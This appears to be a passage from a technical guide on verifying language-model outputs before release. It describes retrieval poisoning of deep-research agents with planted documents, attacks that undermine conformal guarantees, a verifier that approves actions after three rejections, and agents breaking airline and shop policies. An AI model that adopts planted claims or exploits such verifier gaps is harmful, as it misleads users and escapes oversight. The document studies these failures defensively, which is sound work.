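Facts can also mislead when the caveats or counterevidence around them are lost, as *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) notes in its study of discussions between several models. A check should therefore cover the separate claims first, then compare the whole output with its main sources to find missing conditions and changes in sequence or cause. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that a model will miss many of these problems, so a person should read any incident timeline that will guide a decision.

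### Retrieval: missing, outdated and mismatched evidence

Some evidence is not in the collection. Of the 99 AVeriTeC claims whose annotators cited web pages, only 39 had every cited page in the archive. When evidence is missing, the right verdict is usually "not settled", and the remedy is to search a different collection, because searching the same one again cannot find a missing page.

Outdated evidence is harder to notice than missing evidence because the search succeeds. An article from the day a flaw became public may correctly report that no fix exists. If the vendor releases a patch a week later, a check that finds only that article will reject a true claim about the patch. The check should compare each passage's date with the period the claim covers, and fetch the vendor's current advisory for details that may change, such as affected versions.

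Many websites also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to visit some or all of their pages. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites excluded at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A rule against one crawler may not affect the search tool that a particular check uses, but a check that can't open the better sources may rely on worse ones. Licensed access helps, and the check should record a blocked page as unavailable instead of treating it as a sign that no evidence exists.

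A search can also return evidence about the wrong thing, such as a product with a similar name. Dixit and Pandey classified 250 of their fact-checking system's errors by hand. Retrieval failures were the largest group, and most of them involved a page about the wrong person, place or thing. The system was also more confident in these errors than in any other kind, so a confidence threshold would let many of them through. Supplying the correct documents raised accuracy on FEVER only from 84.7% to 86.8%, so better retrieval alone would not have fixed every error.

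For security claims, a program can catch many mismatches by requiring the passage and the claim to share a CVE number, product and release line before passing them to the judge.

### When authoritative evidence distracts

A reliable source can still be unsuitable for the claim. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested 1,752 health claims from five datasets, using abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They compared verdicts based on the claim alone, the claim with retrieved abstracts, and the claim with the datasets' own reference evidence. The table gives the average macro-F1 for nine trained classifiers and three language models that returned only a verdict.

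| Judge | Claim alone | With PubMed abstracts | With reference evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Language models | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

Both kinds of judge did much better when given the reference evidence, so they could use suitable evidence when they had it. The search returned results for 87% of the claims, but for claims whose original abstract was known, that abstract appeared in the first ten results only 22% of the time.

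The effect of the PubMed abstracts depended on the type of claim. They raised the language models' score from 0.12 to 0.50 on PubMedQA and from 0.29 to 0.49 on SciFact, two datasets about biomedical research. On PUBHEALTH, which includes news and misinformation and makes up more than half of the test, the score fell from 0.26 to 0.22. On HealthFC, another public-health dataset, the abstracts improved the language models' verdicts but reduced the probability that the classifiers gave to the correct verdict.

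Deka and Singh therefore recommend selective retrieval. When they used PubMed only for the datasets where it had helped the classifiers, the classifiers reached 0.57 and the language models 0.38. These gains are probably overstated, because they chose the datasets using results from the same test.

In that experiment, a judge without retrieved evidence relied on what it had learned in training. A release check should not do this, because the fabrication may have come from the model's memory. It should use a collection that suits the claim, such as vendors' advisories for affected versions or a company's own policies for permitted settings, and hold the claim if no suitable collection exists.

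### Judgement: silence, numbers and inconsistent verdicts

A judge may treat a passage on the right subject as proof even when it doesn't address the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues' test included 65 Wikipedia claims whose correct label was "not enough information". With a selected evidence collection that often contained nothing on the subject, the judge and the rules applied to its answers labeled 49 of them correctly. With all of Wikipedia available, they labeled only 14 correctly, and 48 of the 51 errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". The researchers did not check whether the annotators had missed good evidence for some of these verdicts.

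If the judge has to quote a sentence for every verdict, a program can confirm that the sentence is in the source, but someone still has to decide whether it supports the claim.

The system also made the opposite error. With selected evidence, it answered "not enough information" for 33 true or false claims, although the judge had all the evidence. In 15 of these cases, the judge did not reach a verdict. Some needed only a simple calculation that a program should do, such as dividing one count by another to check a percentage. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system that checks financial claims against company filings with a solver, a program that tests whether numerical and logical conditions can all be true together. This system accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92.

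In the other 18 cases, a later rule replaced the judge's verdict. One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge correctly reasoned that the claim was false but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim.

Another rule required extra proof for claims about what someone had said. It was triggered by words such as "declared", so it also applied to a claim that the first coronavirus case in a county "had been declared" by a certain date. Together, the rules lowered the number of correct AVeriTeC verdicts from 71 to 65.

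These errors matter less for a release check than for a benchmark, because a check would hold back the false Labor Day claim either way. The problem is that it would also hold back true claims for no good reason. Anyone who adds such rules should count how many correct verdicts the rules overturn.

Using a larger model as the judge may not solve the problem. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same passages for 215 claims that were either true or false. Depending on the model, the system answered "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of the claims, and the 9-billion-parameter model did so least often. That model's verdicts also varied between runs, with 20 of 293 changing when the researchers resent identical requests.

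### The length and order of the evidence

Irrelevant text around the evidence can also change a verdict. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested five open models on claims from three datasets. They always included the correct evidence but varied its position in unrelated text about llamas, using 11 positions from the beginning to the end. The total length ranged from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

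Accuracy generally fell as the text grew longer, and it was lower when the evidence was in the middle. On the FEVEROUS dataset, Llama 3.1 70B was 62% accurate without evidence and 82% accurate with the evidence alone. Its accuracy stayed at 83% or 84% at every length when the evidence was at the start of the text. When the evidence was 70% of the way through, accuracy fell from 83% in the shortest text to 64% in a text of about 8,000 tokens, hardly better than with no evidence.

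In some cases, models were less accurate with buried evidence than with no evidence. Qwen3 8B judged 79% of climate claims correctly from memory, but only 33% when the evidence was 80% of the way through a text of about 4,000 tokens. The larger Qwen3 32B was much more stable, so the effect depends on the model. These models are small or old by current standards, and real search results are rarely as irrelevant as the text surrounding the evidence here, an article about llamas.

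A check can reduce the problem by judging one claim at a time against a few short passages, with the most relevant first. It can also repeat important judgements with the passages in a different order and hold back the claim if the verdict changes.

### False and planted documents

A judge can read a passage correctly and still approve a false claim if the passage is wrong. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an agent's answers to health questions with and without Google Search. In most of the cases the researchers reviewed, the agent became more accepting of risky treatments after searching, often because it had found unreliable pages such as personal blogs.

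An attacker can also plant a false document for an agent to find. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured the effect on agents that search repeatedly and write long reports. They chose 100 research tasks, set a false conclusion for each, and produced credible-looking documents that supported it. They added these documents to the agents' search results without publishing them on the web. They tested two open-source agents, each with three models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research.

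An average of 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion when a document was planted, compared with none when no document was planted. Adding more documents had no consistent effect, and a document's rank in the search results made little difference. A real attacker would first have to get the document into the agent's search results, so 54.7% is not the success rate of a real attack.

The agents often failed to use knowledge that their models could apply in a simpler setting. Before the test, five models checked each document separately, and the researchers kept only the documents that all five identified as misleading. Three of these models then powered the open-source agents that adopted the false conclusions. This supports checking claims one at a time in a separate step.

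Zhu and colleagues also told the agents to verify what they found, and had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. The agents adopted fewer false conclusions with each defence, but still adopted some even when the researchers combined the two. The second agent searched the same contaminated results as the first, so a release check should use a collection that the original agent's search results can't influence.

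### When several pages are one source

Several pages that make the same claim may all have copied it from one place, so their agreement doesn't necessarily confirm it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy on another outlet's site. Most of the copies came from news agencies, outlets with the same owner, or licensed content.

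They then tested whether copies persuade language models. Four models judged 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could rely only on the supplied reports. The last column shows the results when a note explained that the three reports were reprints of one story.

| Judge | Accepted with one report | Accepted with three copies | Accepted with three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
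| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The copies strongly influenced the two smaller models, and the note had no significant effect on them. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was too small to rule out chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently followed the note, but Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost any single report. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites two other studies in which models detected signs of shared origin or poor reliability but did not reliably use them.

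It is therefore safer to remove the copies before the judge sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into real news articles and then showed the judge only one report from each group of copies. Without this step, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the copies were exact and 14% when a language model had reworded them. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 for Llama 3.2.

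Comparing the wording of articles linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the versions that language models had reworded. A second test looked for names that were not in the earlier report, since a new report usually mentions new people or places. It recognised most of the reworded versions but only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same source. Neither test can detect publishers who agree to spread the same false claim in separately written articles.

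### Text that a model invented

Copying can also spread a model's fabrications. People copied the name of an invented package, react-codeshift, from one repository to another, so a check that searched the web for it would have found hundreds of apparent confirmations, all stemming from a single fabrication.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) notes that AI-written text is already common online and that AI systems retrieve it. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) warn that such text can crowd out other sources and then let harmful content into the evidence. In their experiments with deliberately harmful pages, a standard keyword search method let through about 19% of the harmful content, while rankers based on language models suppressed more of it.

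A company's internal documents can have the same problem. For example, a check that treated Meta's internal forum as trusted could later have retrieved the agent's wrong advice as evidence. Companies should label text written by agents and exclude it from the evidence until a person has reviewed it.

### Provenance and trusted collections

A check should store the provenance of each passage, meaning where its information came from, including the publisher, the date and any source the passage cites. If five articles about a software flaw all cite the vendor's advisory, the check should retrieve the advisory and treat the articles as repetitions of it. Two sources count as independent only if they obtained the information separately, as when two laboratories each test the software.

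A trusted collection limits who can add evidence. An attacker would have to break into a vendor's website or deceive its staff to change the vendor's advisory. The collection still needs an owner who removes outdated documents and corrects errors. It also has to suit the claim, as the PubMed results show. When only the open web covers a claim that would lead to a risky action, the check can require two sources of independent origin.

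### Claims that no retrieved document can settle

Some parts of an output aren't factual claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives examples and hypothetical cases as text that a checker shouldn't expect to verify. Other statements are factual, but no existing document can confirm them:

- **New findings.** If an agent discovers a software flaw, no advisory describes it yet. Finding nothing says little about whether the flaw exists, so someone has to reproduce it.
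- **Predictions.** A document can show that an expert expects attacks on a flaw within a month, but not that the attacks will happen. The check can support a sentence that attributes the forecast to the expert.
- **Private facts.** A public advisory lists the vulnerable versions of Jenkins, but only a company's own systems show which version it runs.
- **Reasoning steps.** Documents may support every premise of an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow. An advisory may list a vulnerable version, and a company's inventory may show that a server runs it, but an attacker may still be unable to reach the server. The check has to test the inference itself, with a program where possible.

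Checking a statement against retrieved sources also doesn't show whether it is safe to act on. "Updating to Jenkins 2.3 removes this flaw" may be correct, but the update could break a plugin the company needs or interrupt a release in progress. A true statement can also mislead a reader, according to the survey of formal methods. An operator who reads that the update removes "this flaw" might assume that version 2.3 has no other serious flaws, which the advisory doesn't cover.

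## Deciding what to release, and what checking costs

A verdict on a claim doesn't settle what should happen to the output. A reader can cope with an unconfirmed remark about a package's history if it comes with a warning, but an installer will act on an unconfirmed package name at once. The check has five possible decisions:

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The remaining risk is smaller than the cost of holding | A package on the company's approved list |
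| Release with a warning | A person will read the output and can look into the doubt | A chat answer with one claim marked "not confirmed" |
| Repair and recheck | A source supplies the right value | A wrong version number that the vendor's advisory corrects |
| Send to a person | The answer depends on something no record contains | Which of two open orders the customer wants to cancel |
| Withhold | No source settles the matter and a mistake would be costly | A payment to an account number of unknown origin |

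A warning is no use to a tool, which will carry out the call anyway.

### The release rule

The check should hold an output when:

chance that it is still wrong × loss if acted on > cost of holding it

The chance of error is the chance that an output is still wrong after the check, and the loss from releasing a wrong output is an average over the possible consequences. The loss from holding an output includes delay, reviewers' time and the value lost when a sound answer arrives late or never. Dividing the loss from holding by the loss from releasing a wrong output gives the highest acceptable chance of error.

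Suppose a user asks in a chat when a programming language first appeared. A wrong date would waste about $2 of the user's time, and withholding the answer would cost 50 cents, so the highest acceptable chance of error is 25%. If the chance of error after checking is 3%, the expected loss from a wrong date is 6 cents, so the answer should be released.

Suppose an agent is about to install a package. An attacker's code would cost the company $200,000, and one in ten wrong packages that pass the check contains such code, so installing a wrong package loses $20,000 on average. A review costs $10, so it is worth doing when the chance that the package is wrong is above 0.05%. If the check leaves a 0.2% chance, the expected loss is $40 and the check should hold the command for review. If the name is also on the company's approved list, the chance might fall to 0.01% and the expected loss to $2,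 so the command can run without review.

These dollar amounts are illustrative, and real estimates will be rough. But the acceptable chance of error is 500 times higher for the chat answer than for the install command, so even poor estimates will usually be good enough to tell the two apart.

A single confidence threshold can't serve both trivia questions and software installation. Dixit and Pandey's fact-checking system gives a verdict of true or false only if its estimated probability of being right is at least 0.60. Haque and colleagues suggest 70 out of 100 as an example threshold for releasing an answer. Either might be adequate for trivia but is too low for installing software.

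### Repairs that do harm

Correcting an output can make a true claim false. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a system that checks and corrects answers about heart disease. People audited 606 of the system's objections and judged that 284 identified real hallucinations and 235 were mistaken. A second model upheld 234 of the correct objections, but also 113 of the mistaken ones.

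Dropping every objection that the second model didn't confirm would have removed 122 false holds but let 50 real errors through. That may be a good trade-off for low-risk text, but not for a drug dose or an install command.

The second model would also have prevented 20 of 44 harmful corrections, because it would not have flagged the original claims. A check can use the second model to decide whether to rewrite a claim, and still hold the claim back from release if the two models disagree and the possible loss is high.

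### Why most holds can be wrong

Even an accurate check can stop more real package names than invented ones, because real names are much more common. Suppose an agent mentions 10,000 package names and 4% are invented, which is close to the rates Churilov measured. A check that catches 95% of the invented names and wrongly stops 5% of the real ones would stop 380 invented names and 480 real ones.

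| | Held | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Real | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 860 | 9,140 | 10,000 |

Only 380 of the 860 holds (44%) are correct. Of the 9,140 released names, 20 are invented, which is the 0.2% in the install example.

Catching every invented name would raise the share of correct holds only to 45%, while halving the false holds would raise it to 61%. A better model would lower the share. If it invented only 0.4% of names, the same check would miss two invented names instead of 20, but reviewers would get 38 correct holds and 498 false ones, so only 7% of holds would be correct.

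*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found this problem in tools that check academic citations. The researchers tested language models and other checkers on 2,526 citations, more than half of which were invented or wrong in some detail. They then calculated how the tools would perform if only 2% of citations were faulty, a rate they consider realistic for a conference. At that rate, about 11% of Claude Opus 4.7's flags would be right. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be 16%, but it missed more than half of the faulty citations in the test. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of them, but fewer than 3% of its flags would be right at the 2% rate.

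If 30% of citations were faulty, 72% of Opus 4.7's flags would be right. The tool could therefore be useful for checking suspicious papers but frustrating when run on all submissions.

### How errors add up over a report

A long output gives the check many chances to be wrong. If a report contains 20 claims and the check judges each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 verdicts are right is:

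0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About a third of reports would contain at least one wrong verdict. False holds add up in the same way. If the check wrongly stops 5% of sound claims, it will stop at least one claim in 64% of error-free reports. Holding only the affected claim is less disruptive than holding the whole report.

In practice, verdicts are rarely independent. A check that relies on one outdated advisory for 20 claims may get them all wrong. If verdicts are 98% accurate, the share of 20-claim reports with no wrong verdicts ranges from 60%, if no report has more than one, to 98%, if each report's verdicts are either all right or all wrong. The average is 0.4 wrong verdicts per report in every case. Clustered errors therefore affect fewer reports, but each affected report contains many more of them, and a spot check of a few reports could easily miss the affected ones.

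Agents' errors are also linked, because each step builds on earlier ones. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that accurate confidence estimates for single steps don't guarantee an accurate estimate for the whole run. In their tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' own confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages of a run could hide overconfidence near the end. Anyone testing a check on an agent should therefore report results for early and late steps separately, along with the share of complete runs in which the check missed nothing.

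### What a verifier changed in customer service

In March 2026 Sah and colleagues measured how an agent's work changes when a verifier can block its actions. They used the simulated airline and online shop described earlier, with 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks. GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B each attempted every task three times under each of three designs, for 2,970 episodes in total.

In the first design, the agent's tool calls ran immediately. The second added a planner, and a verifier to check each proposed action against general rules. The third also gave the verifier the company's policies. The same model played all the roles. If the verifier rejected an action, the agent could revise it, but after three rejections in one turn the system carried out the last proposal anyway.

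Each cell in the table gives the percentage of episodes that succeeded without a safety violation, followed by the percentage that succeeded with one.

| Model and task | No verifier | Verifier with general rules | Verifier with company policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0 / 22.7 | 0.7 / 24.7 | 0.0 / 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0 / 21.2 | 0.0 / 20.0 | 0.6 / 20.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7 / 28.0 | 5.3 / 20.7 | 4.7 / 20.7 |
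| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6 / 2.3 | 4.4 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 2.6 |

GLM-4-9B showed the clearest improvement, on the airline tasks, where its safe successes rose from one to eight out of 150 episodes. Its total success rate fell slightly, from 28.7% to 26.0%. For GPT-OSS-20B, almost every success still involved a violation. The study's broad definition of a violation may make the safe-success figures too low.

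The verifier did help in some episodes. In one, the agent was about to change a flight booking without checking the customer's identity. The verifier rejected the action, and the agent then asked for identification and completed the task safely.

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant actions in the shop. That percentage can't be based on all the violations they counted, because the verifier intervened in only half of the shop episodes that had one, while 93.7% of all the model's shop episodes contained an identifier that broke the rules.

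A likely explanation is that the verifier's instructions required it to approve any tool that searches for a customer, so it would let an agent look up an invented name and postcode.

The researchers describe the agents as poor at recovering after the verifier blocks them, but their results don't show much difference in success rates. Episodes with a rejection and no technical error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither. Episodes with both succeeded only 7.7% of the time.

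### Longer conversations

Sah and colleagues measured success after different numbers of turns (exchanges between the agent and the simulated customer), but did not vary the length of the tasks. GPT-OSS-20B gained little after ten turns. GLM-4-9B needed more turns on the airline tasks. Its success rate rose from 14.7% after ten turns to 28.7% after 30 without a verifier, and from 14.0% to 25.3% with the policy verifier.

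The planner and verifier mainly delayed early successes. After five turns, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0% of airline episodes without them and 9.3% with the policy verifier. After 15 turns, the rates were 22.7% and 22.0%. The 15-turn figures for GLM-4-9B are less reliable, because its airline result without a verifier is 17.3% in one table and 22.0% in another.

In a separate test, the researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B in the shop with limits of 10 to 80 turns. Success rose from 3.2% with 15 turns to 5.2% with 30, then stopped improving, and safe success stayed near zero at every limit. It is unclear why these rates were so far below the 20% or more in the main experiment. The simulated customers behaved somewhat randomly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Extra turns gave the agents more time to finish, but there is little evidence that they made the agents safer.

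The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens and 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the simple agent. The researchers call this increase the "verifier tax", although part of it comes from the planner rather than from checking.

### Delay and price

A check written as ordinary code adds almost no delay. *VERITYGATE* (2026), which compares a model's explanations with structured data, checked 14 claims in a median of nine millionths of a second. Calling a language model takes seconds. The table gives Kim and colleagues' results for checking one citation at a time, with prices estimated from May 2026 list prices.

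| Checker | Faulty citations caught | Sound citations flagged | Median delay | Price per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 10.0% | 1.1 s | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2.0 s | $1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 2.4 s | $5.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 7.3 s | $3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a lookup tool | 99.0% | 43.1% | 9.6 s | $13.25 |

The lookup tool made Sonnet 4.6 slower, more expensive and much more likely to flag sound citations. Models with lookup tools tended to flag a citation as soon as one search found no match, even though no database lists every paper.

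The researchers then tested fixed rules for flagging citations based on lookups in three databases. Flagging a citation if any database lacked it caught 83.5% of faulty citations, but also wrongly flagged 72.9% of sound ones. Flagging it only if all three lacked it reduced false alarms to 4.9%, but caught only 25.1% of faulty citations, because many of these describe real papers with wrong details. The researchers' own tool also compares the details, and it caught 82.0% of faulty citations while wrongly flagging 5.1% of sound ones. They developed it alongside the test, so it may do less well on other citations.

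Checking a whole answer takes several steps. *FinGround* (2026), a system for financial questions, added a median of 2.4 seconds per question, and 3.8 seconds or more for the slowest 5%. Splitting the answer into claims and judging them took more than half of that time. Judging claims in batches cut this stage from 4.8 to 2.1 seconds in slow cases. The cardiology system cost about 1.7 cents per question for each run.

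Small entailment models can further reduce the computation needed for checking. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that these models matched or beat language models at scoring claims about people, and reported that they used more than 100 times less computation. Their figures give about 29 times less than a single call to the least computationally demanding language model they list. The larger number would fit if each claim needed five calls, as in some of their tests.

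Reviewers' time will often cost more than the checks themselves. At two minutes each, the 860 holds in the package example would take almost 29 hours to review, while 10,000 model checks would cost about $133 even at the highest price in the table. A more expensive check is worthwhile if it prevents enough false holds.

### What a statistical guarantee promises

Conformal prediction is a method for setting a threshold with a known error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it to text. Their method removes uncertain claims until the rest meet a target, such as a 90% chance that every remaining claim is correct:

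1. Collect example questions and answers, and have people mark each claim as correct or incorrect.
2. Give every claim a confidence score.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would remove all its incorrect claims.
4. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest. With 99 answers and a 90% target, choose the 90th.
5. Remove any claim in a new answer that doesn't score above the chosen threshold.

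The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new answer comes from the same source as the 99 examples, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. There is a 90% chance that it falls in one of the lowest 90, and in that case the chosen threshold removes every incorrect claim. The general formula is:

chance that all remaining claims are correct ≥ 1 − α

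α is the permitted error rate, 10% in this example. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate, but the method then has to remove more correct claims.

In tests with GPT-4, the share of biographies with no incorrect claims rose from 30% to 80%, and most of the claims remained. But an empty answer also counts as correct, and Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative answers.

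The guarantee is also an average over questions, so a method can meet a 90% target by being right almost always on common questions and much less often on obscure ones. It does not extend to a series of outputs. If each of 20 outputs has a 95% guarantee, the 5% risks could add up to a 100% chance that at least one output is wrong.

### When the guarantee fails

The argument about ranks requires exchangeability, meaning the new case could have appeared anywhere among the examples without changing the probabilities. Chen and colleagues broke this condition by setting the threshold with claims from GPT-4 and applying it to claims from another model. Accuracy fell below the target in several tests, most clearly in mathematics. A company that replaces its model without collecting new examples would take the same risk.

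They also replaced some of the correct claims with plausible false ones, and accuracy fell sharply as the share of false claims grew. Adding enough false claims to the examples restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. A defender would also have to know roughly how many false claims to expect.

An attacker can search for false claims that receive high scores. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that advise on machine maintenance, therefore makes no claim about probability during an attack. It still uses a conformal range, but calculates it only from sensor readings, which planted text can't change. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes how social pressure on a model also undermines a guarantee based on clean examples.

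The guarantee also depends on the reference being correct. Conformal prediction can therefore help choose a threshold for routine errors, but it does not protect against a poisoned registry.

### Building an acceptance test

An acceptance test should contain the cases that the check will find difficult, as well as ordinary ones:

| Test item | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A well-known package that fits the task | Release |
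| A legitimate package published after the model's training ended | Release once its origin is confirmed |
| An invented name that nobody has registered | Hold |
| An invented name that someone has since registered | Hold |
| A real package that doesn't fit the task | Replace or hold |
| Any package while the registry is unavailable | Hold as unknown |

The team can add the newly registered names to a private copy of the registry, so the test doesn't publish anything. The test should also include legitimate new items, because some checkers flag anything unfamiliar as invented. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of sound citations when Kim and colleagues used papers published in 2021–2023, and 76% when they used papers from 2024–2025. Opus 4.7's false alarm rate hardly changed.

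People should also check the labels. Churilov's corrections removed a fifth of the items labelled as invented, and Kim and colleagues found 27 real papers among the citations they had labelled as faulty.

The number of test items limits how low a miss rate the test can show. If the check catches all of 300 invented names, the true miss rate could still be about 1%. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, a team would have to test about 3,000 invented names without a miss, and those names would have to resemble the ones that occur in actual use.

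### Misses, false holds and silence

A check can look accurate if its score ignores the cases it didn't decide. The tool that Kim and colleagues built left 14% of citations undecided, and they scored it in three ways:

| Treatment of undecided citations | Faulty citations caught | Sound citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 99.2% | 5.6% |
| Treat them as sound | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Treat them as faulty | 98.7% | 14.0% |

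Which row to use depends on whether the release system releases or holds undecided items. The first row leaves out most of the misses if the system releases them, and most of the false holds if it holds them. A report on the check should therefore give the misses, the false holds and the share of undecided items together.

An evaluation of checking should also count requests that end without a useful answer, since self-refinement reduced invented skill names mostly by making models recommend less. In tests of *VERITYGATE*, 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations contained no claim that passed verification, compared with 1.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The paper recommends requiring a minimum number of verified claims, using a fixed fallback template, or switching to a stronger model.

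### Testing again after a change

A model can change even if its name stays the same. Kim and colleagues ran the same test, with the same prompt and settings, in May and September 2026. Opus 4.7 caught 75.2% of faulty citations in May and 90.6% in September, but its false alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. If 2% of 10,000 citations were faulty, that would mean about 30 fewer misses and 800 more false alarms. Rewording the prompt also changed models' false alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points.

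The team should repeat the acceptance test after any change to the model, the prompt, the source or the code that extracts claims. It should also run the test on a schedule, because a provider may change a model without announcing it. Using a dated version of the model, if the provider offers one, makes unannounced changes less likely.

### When the source is unavailable

During the citation tests, the Semantic Scholar database rejected the researchers' access key. Treating this kind of failure as "no record found" will cause a checker to flag sound citations, but skipping the lookup will let faulty ones through.

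If a check fails because its source is unavailable, an install command or a payment should wait until the source is available again. A low-risk chat answer can go out with a note that the check could not confirm it. Running out of time or attempts should never count as approval, as it did after three rejections in the customer service experiment. That happened in only 28 episodes, but an attacker could try to cause it.

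### Reviewers who approve by habit

Sending a held output to a person reduces the risk only if that person examines it. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. Reviewers would develop the same habit of approving without checking if nine out of ten holds were false alarms.

The review screen should show why the install was held and the evidence, such as the package's creation date and a link to the project's official instructions. It could require the reviewer to select the source that confirms the package's name before approving the install. If there is no such source, the approve button should stay disabled.

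The team can measure reviewers' attention by adding harmless test items with known errors to the queue. If reviewers start approving these items, the team should reduce false holds or divide the queue among more people. For irreversible actions, the team can require a second reviewer who doesn't see the first reviewer's decision.
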